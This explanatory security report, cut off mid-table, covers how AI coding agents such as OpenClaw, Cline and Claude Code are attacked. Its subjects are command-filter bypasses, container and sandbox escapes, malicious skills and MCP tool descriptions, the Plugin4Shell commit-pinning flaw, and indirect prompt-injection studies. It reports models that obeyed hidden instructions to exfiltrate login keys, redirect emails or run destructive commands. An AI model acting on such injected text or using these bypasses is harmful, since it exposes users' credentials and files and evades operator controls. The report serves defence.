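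One flaw in OpenClaw's command filter involved commands split over two lines. When a line ends with a backslash, the shell joins it to the next line. The filter searched for the symbols that mark a nested command, but an attacker could put the line break between those symbols. The filter then missed the nested command, and the shell joined the lines and ran it. Since version 2026.2.22, the filter has rejected any command that contains such a line continuation, without trying to interpret it. GCVE's *GHSA-9868-VXMX-W862* (2026) advised operators who couldn't update yet to make OpenClaw ask before every command or refuse all commands.

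Another flaw involved BusyBox and Toybox, which each pack many small tools, including a shell, into one program. When a user permanently approved a command, OpenClaw saved the location of the program that the command started. For some wrappers, which are programs that start other programs, it saved the inner program's location instead. But it didn't recognise BusyBox or Toybox as wrappers, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G*, so permanently approving one harmless command run through BusyBox's shell also approved every later command run the same way.

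The developers added a function to find the inner tool, and OpenClaw stopped saving the approval if it couldn't identify the tool safely. This fix shipped in version 2026.2.23, but OSV's *CVE-2026-43530* (2026) lists that version as the first affected by another BusyBox and Toybox flaw. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of the advisory, version 2026.4.12 treats both programs as opaque and refuses unsafe uses.

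The remaining flaw involved abbreviated options. OpenClaw treats some programs as safe unless the command uses certain options. The `sort` program, for example, has an option that makes it start another program to compress temporary files. OpenClaw blocked the option's full name, but many programs on Linux also accept a shortened name if only one option matches it. The filter didn't recognise the shortened name and allowed it. Version 2026.2.23 expands abbreviations before checking them and rejects any option it can't identify.

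OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) gives the abbreviation flaw a severity score of 8.8, while GCVE's record rates the line-joining flaw moderate. Both flaws could let a command run without the approval it needed, so the difference in ratings is a poor reason to patch one first. Neither flaw affected operators who had left the filter off, but those operators' commands ran without this check.

### The same mistake in new forms

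The three flaws were part of a longer series. GitLab's *GHSA-3hcm-ggvf-rch5* (2026) describes an earlier way to hide a nested command, and OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) describes an earlier problem with permanent approvals. Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs* describes a later case in which the nested command was inside a heredoc, a block of input text written as part of the command. Corgea also describes a case in which the filter checked the program inside a wrapper but ignored what the wrapper itself did. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory*, a withdrawn second record of that flaw, lists the fixed version.

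| First fixed version | What the filter missed |
|---|---|
| 2026.2.2 | A nested command inside quotation marks |
| 2026.2.22 | A nested command whose symbols were on two lines |
| 2026.2.22 | A permanent approval that covered a wrapper and anything it started |
| 2026.2.23 | The same problem with BusyBox and Toybox |
| 2026.2.23 | A forbidden option with a shortened name |
| 2026.4.12 | BusyBox and Toybox again |
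| 2026.4.22 | A nested command in a heredoc |
| 2026.5.26 | The effects of a wrapper around a permitted program |

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that all three February flaws came from assuming that a command's text reliably shows what it does. The later cases support this explanation, because researchers found other gaps after each repair closed one. A complete filter would have to reproduce the shell's rules and account for the options of every permitted program. The most durable repairs in the series instead reject whatever the filter can't interpret, although they also block some legitimate commands.

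### Adversa AI's survey of eleven agents

The security company Adversa AI found a flaw similar to OpenClaw's in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, and then tested ten other popular open-source agents. The company's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that ten of the eleven agents could let a hostile command reach the shell.

The researchers copied each project's code at a recorded version and tested its filter directly, with between 13 and 23 cases for most agents. The cases covered five ways of disguising a harmful command:

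- adding quotation marks that the shell removes
- replacing spaces with a variable that the shell turns back into spaces
- using a nested command to produce the name of the harmful program
- encoding the command, then decoding it and passing it to a shell
- using an ordinary program with an option that makes it destructive.

They then ran a complete attack on the agents with a weakness, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They planted instructions in places such as project files and MCP server replies, and checked whether the agent had changed a marker file on the test machine.

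| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares patterns with the original text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | All five disguises worked on Hermes. opencode missed 16 of 16 cases and Goose missed 22 of 23 |
| Splits the command into words first | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Cline missed 2 of 13 cases with its stricter settings, and Roo Code missed 4 of 18 |
| Has no filter and relies on the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
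| Runs commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected by default, but not if the operator turns off the container |

The headline figure of ten agents combines three different problems. Only five had a filter that the researchers bypassed. Three had no filter by default, and two had containers that worked until the researchers turned them off with a documented setting. The fractions in the table don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers chose the cases to expose weaknesses.

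A full attack also requires the model to produce the harmful command and the agent to run it without user approval. The model reliably refused direct requests, but it often complied when the same command appeared to be part of a routine task. In one test of Cline, the model detected the injected instruction and ran a harmless search instead, but it produced the destructive command after the researchers reworded the instruction to sound more authoritative. Automatic approval is common in systems that test code without a person present. In Aider, a hostile project can include a settings file that turns on automatic testing, so the user doesn't have to enable anything.

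All the live attacks used the same model and ran on Macs, and Adversa AI did not test closed-source agents such as Cursor. The report doesn't include responses from the projects' maintainers, so it gives only one side of any disagreement about which of these behaviours count as vulnerabilities.

Any command filter can miss harmful instructions in a file that the command uses. In one of the live attacks, the researchers changed a project's build file so that running its tests would delete the user's cloud credentials. Plandex read the file and then ran the tests. Even a filter that parsed the command perfectly would have found only a request to run the tests, because the deletion was in the file.

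### What Continue did differently

The remaining agent was Continue, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. Its filter has five steps:

1. It splits the command into words using the shell's rules for quotation marks.
2. It looks for variables, and asks the user for permission if it finds any.
3. It checks each nested command separately, and never treats the whole command as safer than the part inside.
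4. It asks for permission if the command passes text to a shell or to a programming language such as Python.
5. It compares the result with a list of destructive commands that it refuses even if the user has allowed them.

None of Adversa AI's 21 disguised commands got through this filter without the user's permission. In a live test, the editor version of Continue refused or asked about all 24 attacks.

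Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips permission requests. In this mode, 18 of the 24 attacks ran or would have run, and two changed the marker file. Continue still blocked the other six because they matched its list of destructive commands. The filter mainly determines which commands need a person's approval, so it loses most of its value when nobody is there to review them.

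Many harmless commands also trigger these approval requests because they contain variables, such as the one for the user's home folder, or nested commands, such as one that inserts today's date in a folder name. Adversa AI says that developers have to approve several harmless commands per session, which encourages them to turn on the automatic mode.

Continue's filter misses nested commands inside quoted text and many programs with destructive options, according to Adversa AI, which still calls the design sound. "Sound" is too strong, but the design is much better than matching patterns against the original text. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days.

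### How settings can undo a container

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the computer's files, processes and network. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to hardware and files.

OpenClaw used to pass its container settings to Docker without checking them. OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026) warns that someone who could influence these settings might use them to:

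- share sensitive folders on the host with the container
- connect the container directly to the host's network
- turn off security profiles that restrict what the container can ask the kernel to do.

Sharing Docker's control socket with an agent's container is especially dangerous. Programs use this socket to give Docker instructions, so an agent that can reach it can start another container with access to the host's entire disk.

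The operator normally supplies the settings, but the advisory notes that an operator might paste in an untrusted configuration. Suwansathit and colleagues add that an attacker could use a malicious plugin, alter the configuration file, or manipulate an agent that can change its own configuration.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, shows why it is hard to stop an agent from changing its own settings. *Understand Filesystem Controls* explains that the agent can change its settings folder by default because it needs to manage its configuration and install skills. For sensitive work, NVIDIA recommends locking the configuration from the host after setup. The agent then can't change it from inside the sandbox, but the operator has to unlock it to make legitimate changes.

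### Why a list of forbidden paths is not enough

OpenClaw's developers fixed the container flaw in version 2026.2.15 by adding 691 lines of code and removing 6. Of the added lines, 208 are in a new module that checks the settings. Suwansathit and colleagues infer from this imbalance that OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and had no protection of its own against dangerous settings. The old code supports this reading because it copied the settings straight into the instructions for Docker.

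The new module refuses to share certain system folders, the administrator's home folder, the Docker socket or any folder that contains them. OpenClaw also blocks direct use of the host's network and any attempt to turn off the security profiles.

A list of forbidden paths protects only the locations its developers thought to include. The list that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce doesn't include ordinary users' home folders, which often contain login keys and browser data. Some Docker installations also keep the control socket in a different place. Even a complete list can fail if the program resolves a path incorrectly.

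Researchers found two gaps within weeks, and version 2026.2.24 fixed both. GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) describes one in which an attacker could bypass the path check by combining a symbolic link with the name of a file or folder that didn't exist yet. The check has to resolve links in the part of the path that exists, even when the last part is missing.

The other gap was in the network settings. OpenClaw blocked the setting that connects a container to the host's network, but not the one that connects it to another container's network, where an agent could reach private services. OSV's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026) gives this flaw scores of 9.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0. The lower score seems more realistic for most installations because, according to the advisory, an attacker would first have to influence a setting that normally only a trusted operator controls.

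An allowlist is safer than a blocklist, as it is for web addresses, and would also block any network mode that Docker adds later. An operator could share only one project folder and allow only the network modes the agent needs, but would have to update the list whenever the agent needs something new.

### Ways around a sandbox

An attacker may be able to bypass a container by using another part of the framework that runs outside it. The security company Snyk found that one of OpenClaw's interfaces for running tools ignored the restrictions on sandboxed sessions. A caller with valid gateway credentials could therefore use tools that the operator had withheld from the agent. Snyk submitted a fix that makes the interface apply those restrictions. It also found that an attacker could change a file path after OpenClaw checked it but before OpenClaw used it, a problem that affects ordinary file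 tools too.

A sandbox can also contain a service that lets attackers in. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a remote desktop service in OpenClaw's browser sandbox that didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could control the sandbox's screen.

Credentials inside a sandbox can let the agent act outside it. NVIDIA gives shells in NemoClaw's sandbox the gateway token so that they can use the gateway. A hostile command in one of those shells could use the token too, and on older versions of OpenClaw a stolen token was enough to rewrite the approval rules.

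Processes in a container should also run under an ordinary account, because an attacker who takes over a process running as root, the administrator account, has a better chance of breaking out of the container. In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers gave its sandbox images an ordinary account. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w7j5-j98m-w679* (2026), three images used for testing still ran everything as root in March.

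### Comparing the alternatives

Developers can remove the shell or put stronger limits on the programs it starts. These measures solve different problems, so they often work best together.

| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments without a shell | Nested commands and other shell tricks | Dangerous options, and permitted programs that start others | Shell features such as wildcards and pipes, which pass one program's output to another |
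| Operating-system sandbox | Access outside the permitted files and, if configured, network addresses | Harm inside those limits, and flaws in the kernel | Separate rules for each operating system, and build tools that fail when they can't use their normal folders |
| Container | Direct access to the host's files and processes | Shared folders, supplied credentials, unsafe settings and flaws in the kernel | Building and updating an image that contains the agent's tools |
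| Virtual machine | The same access, and most direct attacks on the host's kernel | Shared folders, supplied credentials and flaws in the virtual machine software | More memory, a slower start and another operating system to update |

To run a program without a shell, the framework gives the operating system the program's name and a list of separate arguments, so nothing interprets the symbols inside an argument. OpenClaw's developers used this method to fix a flaw in how the software saved Claude login details on a Mac. The old code inserted a login token into a shell command, while the new code passes the token as a separate argument, according to GitLab.

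This method would have prevented OpenClaw's line-joining flaw, but not the other two flaws from February. BusyBox can start a shell itself, and `sort` accepts shortened options whether or not a shell starts it. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports that attackers could run code remotely in three popular, unnamed agents by passing hostile arguments to approved commands. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the options in advance and letting the model supply only the data. Many programs also accept a marker and treat everything after it as data.

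An operating-system sandbox applies its limits when a program tries to open a file or make a connection, so disguising the command doesn't get around them. Linux has Landlock for restricting file access, and macOS has its own sandbox system. These tools suit a coding agent that works directly on a developer's computer, because they can let it change one project while blocking access to the rest of the home folder. They can't block harmful changes to the project without also blocking useful ones, so the developer still needs a backup.

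Adversa AI suggests a simpler temporary measure, which is to change the variable that tells programs where the user's home folder is. This protects login keys and other secrets only from programs that look for them in the default place. Adversa AI says it removes them from the agent's reach, but the files don't move, and the agent still has permission to read them using their full path. Running the agent under a separate user account without access to those files is stronger protection.

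Containers work well for disposable tasks. When Adversa AI made SWE-agent run a destructive command inside its default container, a marker file on the host was unchanged. The container would have protected much less if the operator had shared the real project and home folder with it, because the valuable files would have been inside.

A virtual machine is a better choice than a container when an agent runs code from strangers. It has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine software to reach the host. On a Mac, Docker already runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. But if the operator shares a folder with the container, the virtual machine doesn't stop the agent from changing files in that folder.

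None of these methods prevents an agent from misusing its legitimate access. For that, operators also need to limit outbound network access and require human approval for risky actions.

### Filters as a guard against accidents

Command filters are still useful because many harmful commands are mistakes. A model that misinterprets a request and tries to delete the wrong folder will usually write an ordinary, undisguised delete command, which a short list of destructive commands can catch with little effort. Such a list can also protect files that the agent has permission to change inside a sandbox.

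Filters can also prevent practical problems. SWE-agent blocks interactive programs, such as text editors, because they would leave the agent waiting for input. Adversa AI approves of this filter because the project presents it as a way to prevent hangs rather than as a security measure.

A filter isn't fully reliable even against accidents. When it blocks a command, the agent may try a different one with the same effect in order to finish the task. The filter's error message should therefore include an instruction to stop and ask the user.

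Adversa AI's main objection is that filters lead people to become overconfident and turn on automatic approval. That justifies describing a filter's purpose accurately, but not removing the filter. Operators can avoid the problem by setting the sandbox's limits as if there were no filter, then adding one.

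## How do plugins and tool servers bring in hostile code?

Filters and sandboxes limit the commands an agent runs, but an attacker can avoid many of these limits by getting the user to install a malicious add-on. A plugin normally has the agent's permissions. *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026 by AIR, a company that sells security tools for add-ons, points out that a malicious plugin therefore doesn't need to gain extra privileges.

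An add-on can do harm through its code as soon as the framework installs or starts it, and through its instructions or tool descriptions when the model reads them. A harmless add-on can also become hostile in a later version, which some machines fetch automatically. For example, many users start MCP servers with the `npx` command. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains that `npx` fetches the newest release every time it runs if its settings ask for the "latest" version.

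### A malicious finance skill

One malicious skill for OpenClaw posed as a finance tool. Its instructions described a separate program as required. The agent told the user to install the program, and the user ran it.

OpenClaw's command filter and sandbox couldn't stop the program because the user ran it directly. A scanner that looks only for harmful code can also miss a skill like this, since the skill can consist entirely of text. An agent that can't run commands can still pass on bad advice to the user.

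Frameworks could reduce the risk by showing users when advice comes from a skill's author. Users can protect themselves by downloading any extra program from its developer's website instead of following the skill's directions.

### Do models obey hostile descriptions?

Li and Gao tested hostile tool descriptions in four applications that use MCP: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. One test tool added two numbers, but its description contained instructions for the model to first read the user's private login key and include it in the tool call, which would send the key to the server's owner.

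In every application with built-in tools, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed descriptions containing instructions to misuse those tools in all five runs. GPT-4o did so in one to four of the five runs, depending on the application. Gemini sometimes identified the instruction as abnormal but still followed it. All three models are now old and there were few runs, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work today.

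In another test, a hostile tool's description included an instruction to change the recipient whenever the model used a different server's email tool. This worked in most combinations of application and model, even though the hostile tool never ran. Three of the four applications hide tool call details by default, so a user might see only that the email had been sent.

Skills carry the same risk. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of the time on Qwen Code. The researchers prepared these files as attacks, so the rates don't measure how many published skills are hostile.

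Openly hostile descriptions seem to be rare among published MCP servers. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) later searched 14,353 servers and found none. Both studies searched for telltale wording, which a careful attacker could avoid.

### Accounts that anyone can claim

Users find MCP servers through online directories called registries. Many registries only link to code on GitHub, and the links may remain after the code has moved or disappeared. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and looked for addresses that a stranger could take over.

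When a developer deletes a GitHub account, its name becomes available to others after 90 days. Whoever registers the name can then recreate the project at the old address, and the registry will send users there. Among 1,379 dead links, Li and Gao found 212 whose account names were available.

Renaming an account creates a similar problem. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but the redirect ends if someone claims the old name and recreates the project. Li and Gao found 304 servers at risk this way. For 139 of them, the developer had also listed the server under the new name, so users could easily pick the wrong entry.

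These 516 servers are about 1% of the listings in the four registries that link to code elsewhere. Li and Gao did not claim any of the names, and their figures count servers that attackers could hijack rather than actual hijackings. The underlying mistake, as with OpenClaw's Telegram users, is treating a name that can pass to someone else as proof of identity.

An attacker with a developer's access token doesn't need to claim an old name. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens that developers had accidentally published in example settings on the mcp.so registry. Five still worked in July 2025. When they repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

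AIR's SkillJacking research reports takeovers on a much larger scale, with 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, hijacked through their repositories (online project folders). Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* repeats these figures but doesn't identify who took over the skills or describe any harm to users. The figures are therefore better evidence of weak ownership checks than of successful theft.

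### Servers that change under the same name

A server can also change while its owner stays the same. Kraishan collected the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 (21,643 servers and 72,606 version records) and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, package or network address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
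| A silent change, with the same identifiers but a different meaning or destination | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| A network address on a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Most of the servers in the 40.6% figure had rewritten their descriptions, and many of those edits were probably harmless. The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more, because users who had already connected to them might start sending data somewhere new. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

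The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a server can change what its tools do without leaving a trace there. Reviewing a server once is also of limited use, because among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. Immature development could explain both the changes and the findings. The comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, which was a strong predictor of findings, so silent changes are at most a reason to look more closely at a server.

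### From 1.06% to 0.18%

Kraishan's scanner searched the servers' code for patterns that suggest a flaw. It flagged 152 of the 14,353 scanned servers for command injection. Kraishan then checked a sample of 42 flagged cases by hand and judged only seven to be real. The corrected estimate follows from these numbers:

```
Flagged servers:     152 / 14,353  = 1.06%
Real cases:          7 / 42        = 16.7%
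Corrected estimate:  1.06% × 16.7% = 0.18%
```

This corresponds to about 25 servers instead of 152. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09% to 0.32%, or roughly 13 to 46 servers.

The scanner was much more accurate for unpinned dependencies, where 39 of 42 sampled cases were real. Correcting for false positives lowered the estimated rate only from 2.96% to 2.75%. A missing version number is visible in a single line of text, while confirming command injection requires tracing data through the program.

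One person did all the checking and counted unclear cases as false alarms, so the true rate of command injection may be somewhat higher. The correction still shows why raw scanner counts are a poor way to compare registries. It also suggests that operators should worry at least as much about what a server downloads as about flaws in its own code.

### When a dependency turns hostile

An add-on usually depends on other people's libraries, which may depend on others. In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of one such library, LiteLLM, on PyPI, Python's public package index. LiteLLM lets a program use many model providers through one interface, so it often has access to the providers' API keys.

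An MCP server or plugin can bring in a library like this without the user choosing it. Reviewing the add-on's own code doesn't reveal the problem, and pinning the add-on to one version doesn't help if its settings accept any new release of the library.

Developers can close this gap with a lock file, which records an exact version and a hash for every dependency, including indirect ones. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents do. An installer that checks these hashes will reject a changed file and won't install a new release until someone updates the lock file.

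### How Plugin4Shell got around pinning

Marketplaces for coding agents use a similar method to keep plugins from changing after review. They pin each plugin to a commit, a saved version of the project's files. The version control program git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash.

AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit without checking that they had received it. Some hosting services allow a git branch, which is a named line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a name matches both a branch and a commit, git uses the branch (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

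Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore create a branch named after the pinned commit, put different code on that branch and make it the default. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot would install that code and treat it as the reviewed version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then referred to it by a temporary name, `FETCH_HEAD`, which an attacker could also use as a branch name.

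The attack had several requirements:

- The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over.
- The victim had to install the plugin or already have it.
- For every agent except Gemini CLI, the plugin had to be on a hosting service that allows branch names resembling hashes. GitHub doesn't, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers do.
- To reach a plugin that was already installed without any action by the user, the agent had to update plugins automatically, and the marketplace had to move the pin to a new commit.

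AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, but someone at the marketplace still has to approve the new pin. An attacker could reach only agents with a suitable plugin, although AIR describes millions of agents as vulnerable. Li and Gao had described hijackable MCP servers almost a year before AIR called Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem.

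The repair is a short check after git has fetched the files:

```python
import subprocess

actual = subprocess.check_output(
    ["git", "rev-parse", "HEAD"], cwd=plugin_folder, text=True
).strip()

if actual != pinned_commit:
    raise RuntimeError("This is not the reviewed version")
```

`HEAD` is git's name for the commit checked out in the folder. The agent has to run this check before it loads anything from the plugin.

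### Which coding agents have a fix?

AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June 2026. *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article by the small technology site Digital Matters, compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | First fixed version | What the vendor has published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Release notes from 16 June that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
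| GitHub Copilot | None found | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Notices that consumer access has ended |

The evidence for Codex is strongest because OpenAI's changelog describes the change. For Claude Code, the version number comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June. The flaw had no CVE by 18 September, and none of the vendors had published an advisory, so an operator who relied on vulnerability databases would have missed it.

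GitHub says its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR replies that Copilot also accepts plugins from other services. Until Microsoft, which owns GitHub, releases a fix, Copilot users can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub.

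According to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, only free users and subscribers to the consumer plans lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that business customers with Standard or Enterprise licences keep the program, as do people who use paid API keys. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* also states that the change doesn't affect those licences. These sources contradict Help Net Security, which writes that Google is deprecating the program altogether.

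Google has promised these business customers further updates, but it told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch this flaw. Companies may therefore be paying for a program that still has the flaw, and they will have to contain or replace the program.

### What each repair can confirm

Marketplaces can't fully fix Plugin4Shell because the agent determines which commit it has received. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude legitimate developers and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI. Other fixes also depend on where the check runs and what it covers.

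| Repair | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verified content hash | The files are the ones someone reviewed | Harm the reviewer overlooked, and anything the plugin downloads later |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key approved the files | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
| Ownership check | The same account still controls the project | A stolen password, or an account whose owner has sold it |
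| Review of updates | Someone has looked at the changes | Well-hidden code, and changes on a remote server |
| No automatic installation | Nothing changes until the user acts | A hostile version that the user installs later |

Verifying a file's hash is the best protection against a swapped file, but it doesn't show that the original was safe. It would not have helped with the finance skill, because the harmful advice was in the skill's own text. Reviewers need to read a skill's instructions as carefully as its code and treat any request to install something else as a warning sign.

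Signatures are more convenient than hashes when a publisher releases updates often, because the hash changes with each release while the publisher's key stays the same. They also prevent attacks through reclaimed GitHub names, since the new owner doesn't have the old key. But an attacker who gains control of the system that signs releases can give users malicious files with valid signatures.

Ownership checks should use GitHub's permanent account and repository numbers instead of names. Registries could store these numbers when a developer submits a server and suspend the listing if its GitHub address later leads to different ones. This takes little effort and would catch the takeovers of abandoned names that Li and Gao describe.

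Remote MCP servers are harder to check because their code runs on someone else's machine, where the user can't verify a hash. Kraishan suggests that applications record a server's host when they first connect and warn the user if it changes. They could do the same with its tool definitions. Neither check helps if the server was hostile from the start, and the operator could still change the code without changing the definitions.

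Frequent warnings would lead users to approve changes without reading them. An application could ask for consent when a server's host changes, which happened to 4.2% of the servers with several versions. It could also show edited descriptions with the changes marked. A new description still needs some review, because the model reads it as part of the prompt.

### Fixed versions or prompt updates?

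Pinning a package to one version protects users from hostile releases but can also leave them with old flaws. For example, a team that pinned Langflow 1.9.0 for its security fixes would soon have needed another update. Automatic updates deliver fixes quickly, but they would deliver a malicious release of a library like LiteLLM just as quickly.

A common compromise is to wait several days before installing ordinary releases but review security fixes immediately. The delay gives others time to notice a malicious release, though it works only if some of them install or scan it first. Attackers may describe a hostile release as an urgent security fix, so the operator should confirm the flaw in an advisory or with the project's maintainers.

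The agent and its plugins can have different update rules. It makes sense to install the agent's own updates promptly, because users already rely on its vendor and the vendor may fix a flaw without announcing it. Someone who waited for an announcement before updating Claude Code could have remained exposed to Plugin4Shell for three months after the fix was available.

Plugins come from many more developers, some of them unknown to the user, so it is safer to pin them and turn off their automatic updates. Someone then has to watch for advisories about the pinned versions. If a plugin has a serious flaw and nobody has time to review the new version, the operator can disable the plugin until the review is done.

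## Which restrictions limit harm before a patch exists?

Until someone finds and fixes a flaw, the damage it can cause depends on which addresses the agent can contact, which credentials it can use, what it can change and what it can do without asking for approval. Limiting these abilities helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. It is also the main protection against prompt injection, which has no ordinary patch.

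### Why a patch can't remove prompt injection

Trusted instructions and fetched pages reach a language model as one sequence of text, so it has no equivalent of the bound parameters that stop SQL injection. Frameworks can label the parts, and developers train models to give priority to text with certain labels, but this training only makes a model less likely to obey an injected instruction.

In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, the security company HiddenLayer reports testing OpenClaw with a web page that contained a hidden instruction. When asked to summarise the page, the agent downloaded and ran a program without requesting approval. The program then added instructions to a file that OpenClaw copies into the system prompt of every new chat, so the attacker could still influence later chats.

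A policy check can't recognise such an attack by its form because, as Suwansathit and colleagues explain, the tool call is legitimate and the check has no information about the intent behind it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats injection in an agent with tools as a problem of authorization rather than content. On this view, the framework should decide whether the agent may perform an action instead of trying to detect hostile text.

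### OpenClaw's unmarked messages

Software changes can still close some of the routes by which hostile text gains authority. OpenClaw can run several sessions, each with its own conversation, and a tool lets one session send a message to another. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages under the role "user". It recorded nothing else about their source, and the receiving session treated a message from another agent as a request from its owner.

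An attacker who hijacked a session with few permissions could send instructions to a more powerful one. CIRCL's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and lists 2026.2.13 as the first fixed version. It advises operators who can't update to disable or restrict messages between sessions.

The fix attaches a record of origin, or provenance, to each message. The record distinguishes an outside user, another session and the system itself. The role is still "user", so model providers accept the conversation as before. OpenClaw now does two things with the record:

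- The code that builds long-term memory skips messages from other sessions.
- The code that prepares the conversation for the model puts a short label in front of them.

The first measure works every time because ordinary code applies it, but the second depends on the model, which can follow the message's instructions despite the label. OpenClaw also rejects any provenance value that isn't on its list. A forged value that is on the list would still pass this check, so the framework has to set the value itself and never copy it from incoming text.

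Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125275 Trust Boundary Violation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a similar mistake elsewhere in OpenClaw, which could pass the output of background commands into later turns as trusted system events. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) reports that OpenClaw also put the name of its working folder into the system prompt without cleaning it, so a folder name with special characters could carry instructions. A framework can strip such characters. It can also limit which sessions may contact each other, since OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's session tools could reach more sessions than some operators intended.

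Suwansathit and colleagues propose tagging every piece of text that enters the prompt, including skill files and tool results, with its source. The framework would use the tags to decide which tool calls to allow. But a tool call doesn't show which text led to it, so once the model has read a stranger's text, the safe assumption is that it may be following that text in any later call.

### How often do hidden instructions still work?

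In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack to the user.

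A 0.5% success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying, and sending an agent many emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and a model may resist one kind of instruction every time.

Newer models do better on this test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These figures come from replaying attacks from the competition, so they don't show how the models would handle attacks tailored to them.

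Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a harder test with 100 tasks. In each task, the agent uses tools from one field, for example to book a tutoring session. The last tool result contains an instruction to call an unrelated tool, such as one that records health measurements. An attack succeeds only if the model calls that tool in its next step with almost exactly the right arguments. Teams of AI agents write the instructions, compare scores and share notes about what works.

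Even the most robust models in this test followed some of the instructions injected by the strongest attackers. Every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, resisted poorly despite high scores on general tests.

Most of the requested actions were harmless, so the models had no safety reason to refuse them and might refuse harmful ones more often. Kurakin and colleagues answer that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. They also switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models, so the results apply only to the models without them.

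Protections outside the model have also failed against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. The study also included a competition for human attackers, with ten models and five defences, where an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

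### Six versions of OpenClaw

The framework around a model also affects what an attacker can do. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw and five products based on it the same 205 harmful or suspicious tasks. They tested OpenClaw itself with two models.

| Product | Tasks carried out (of 205) | Taking credentials (of 14) | Sending data out (of 15) |
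|---|---|---|---|
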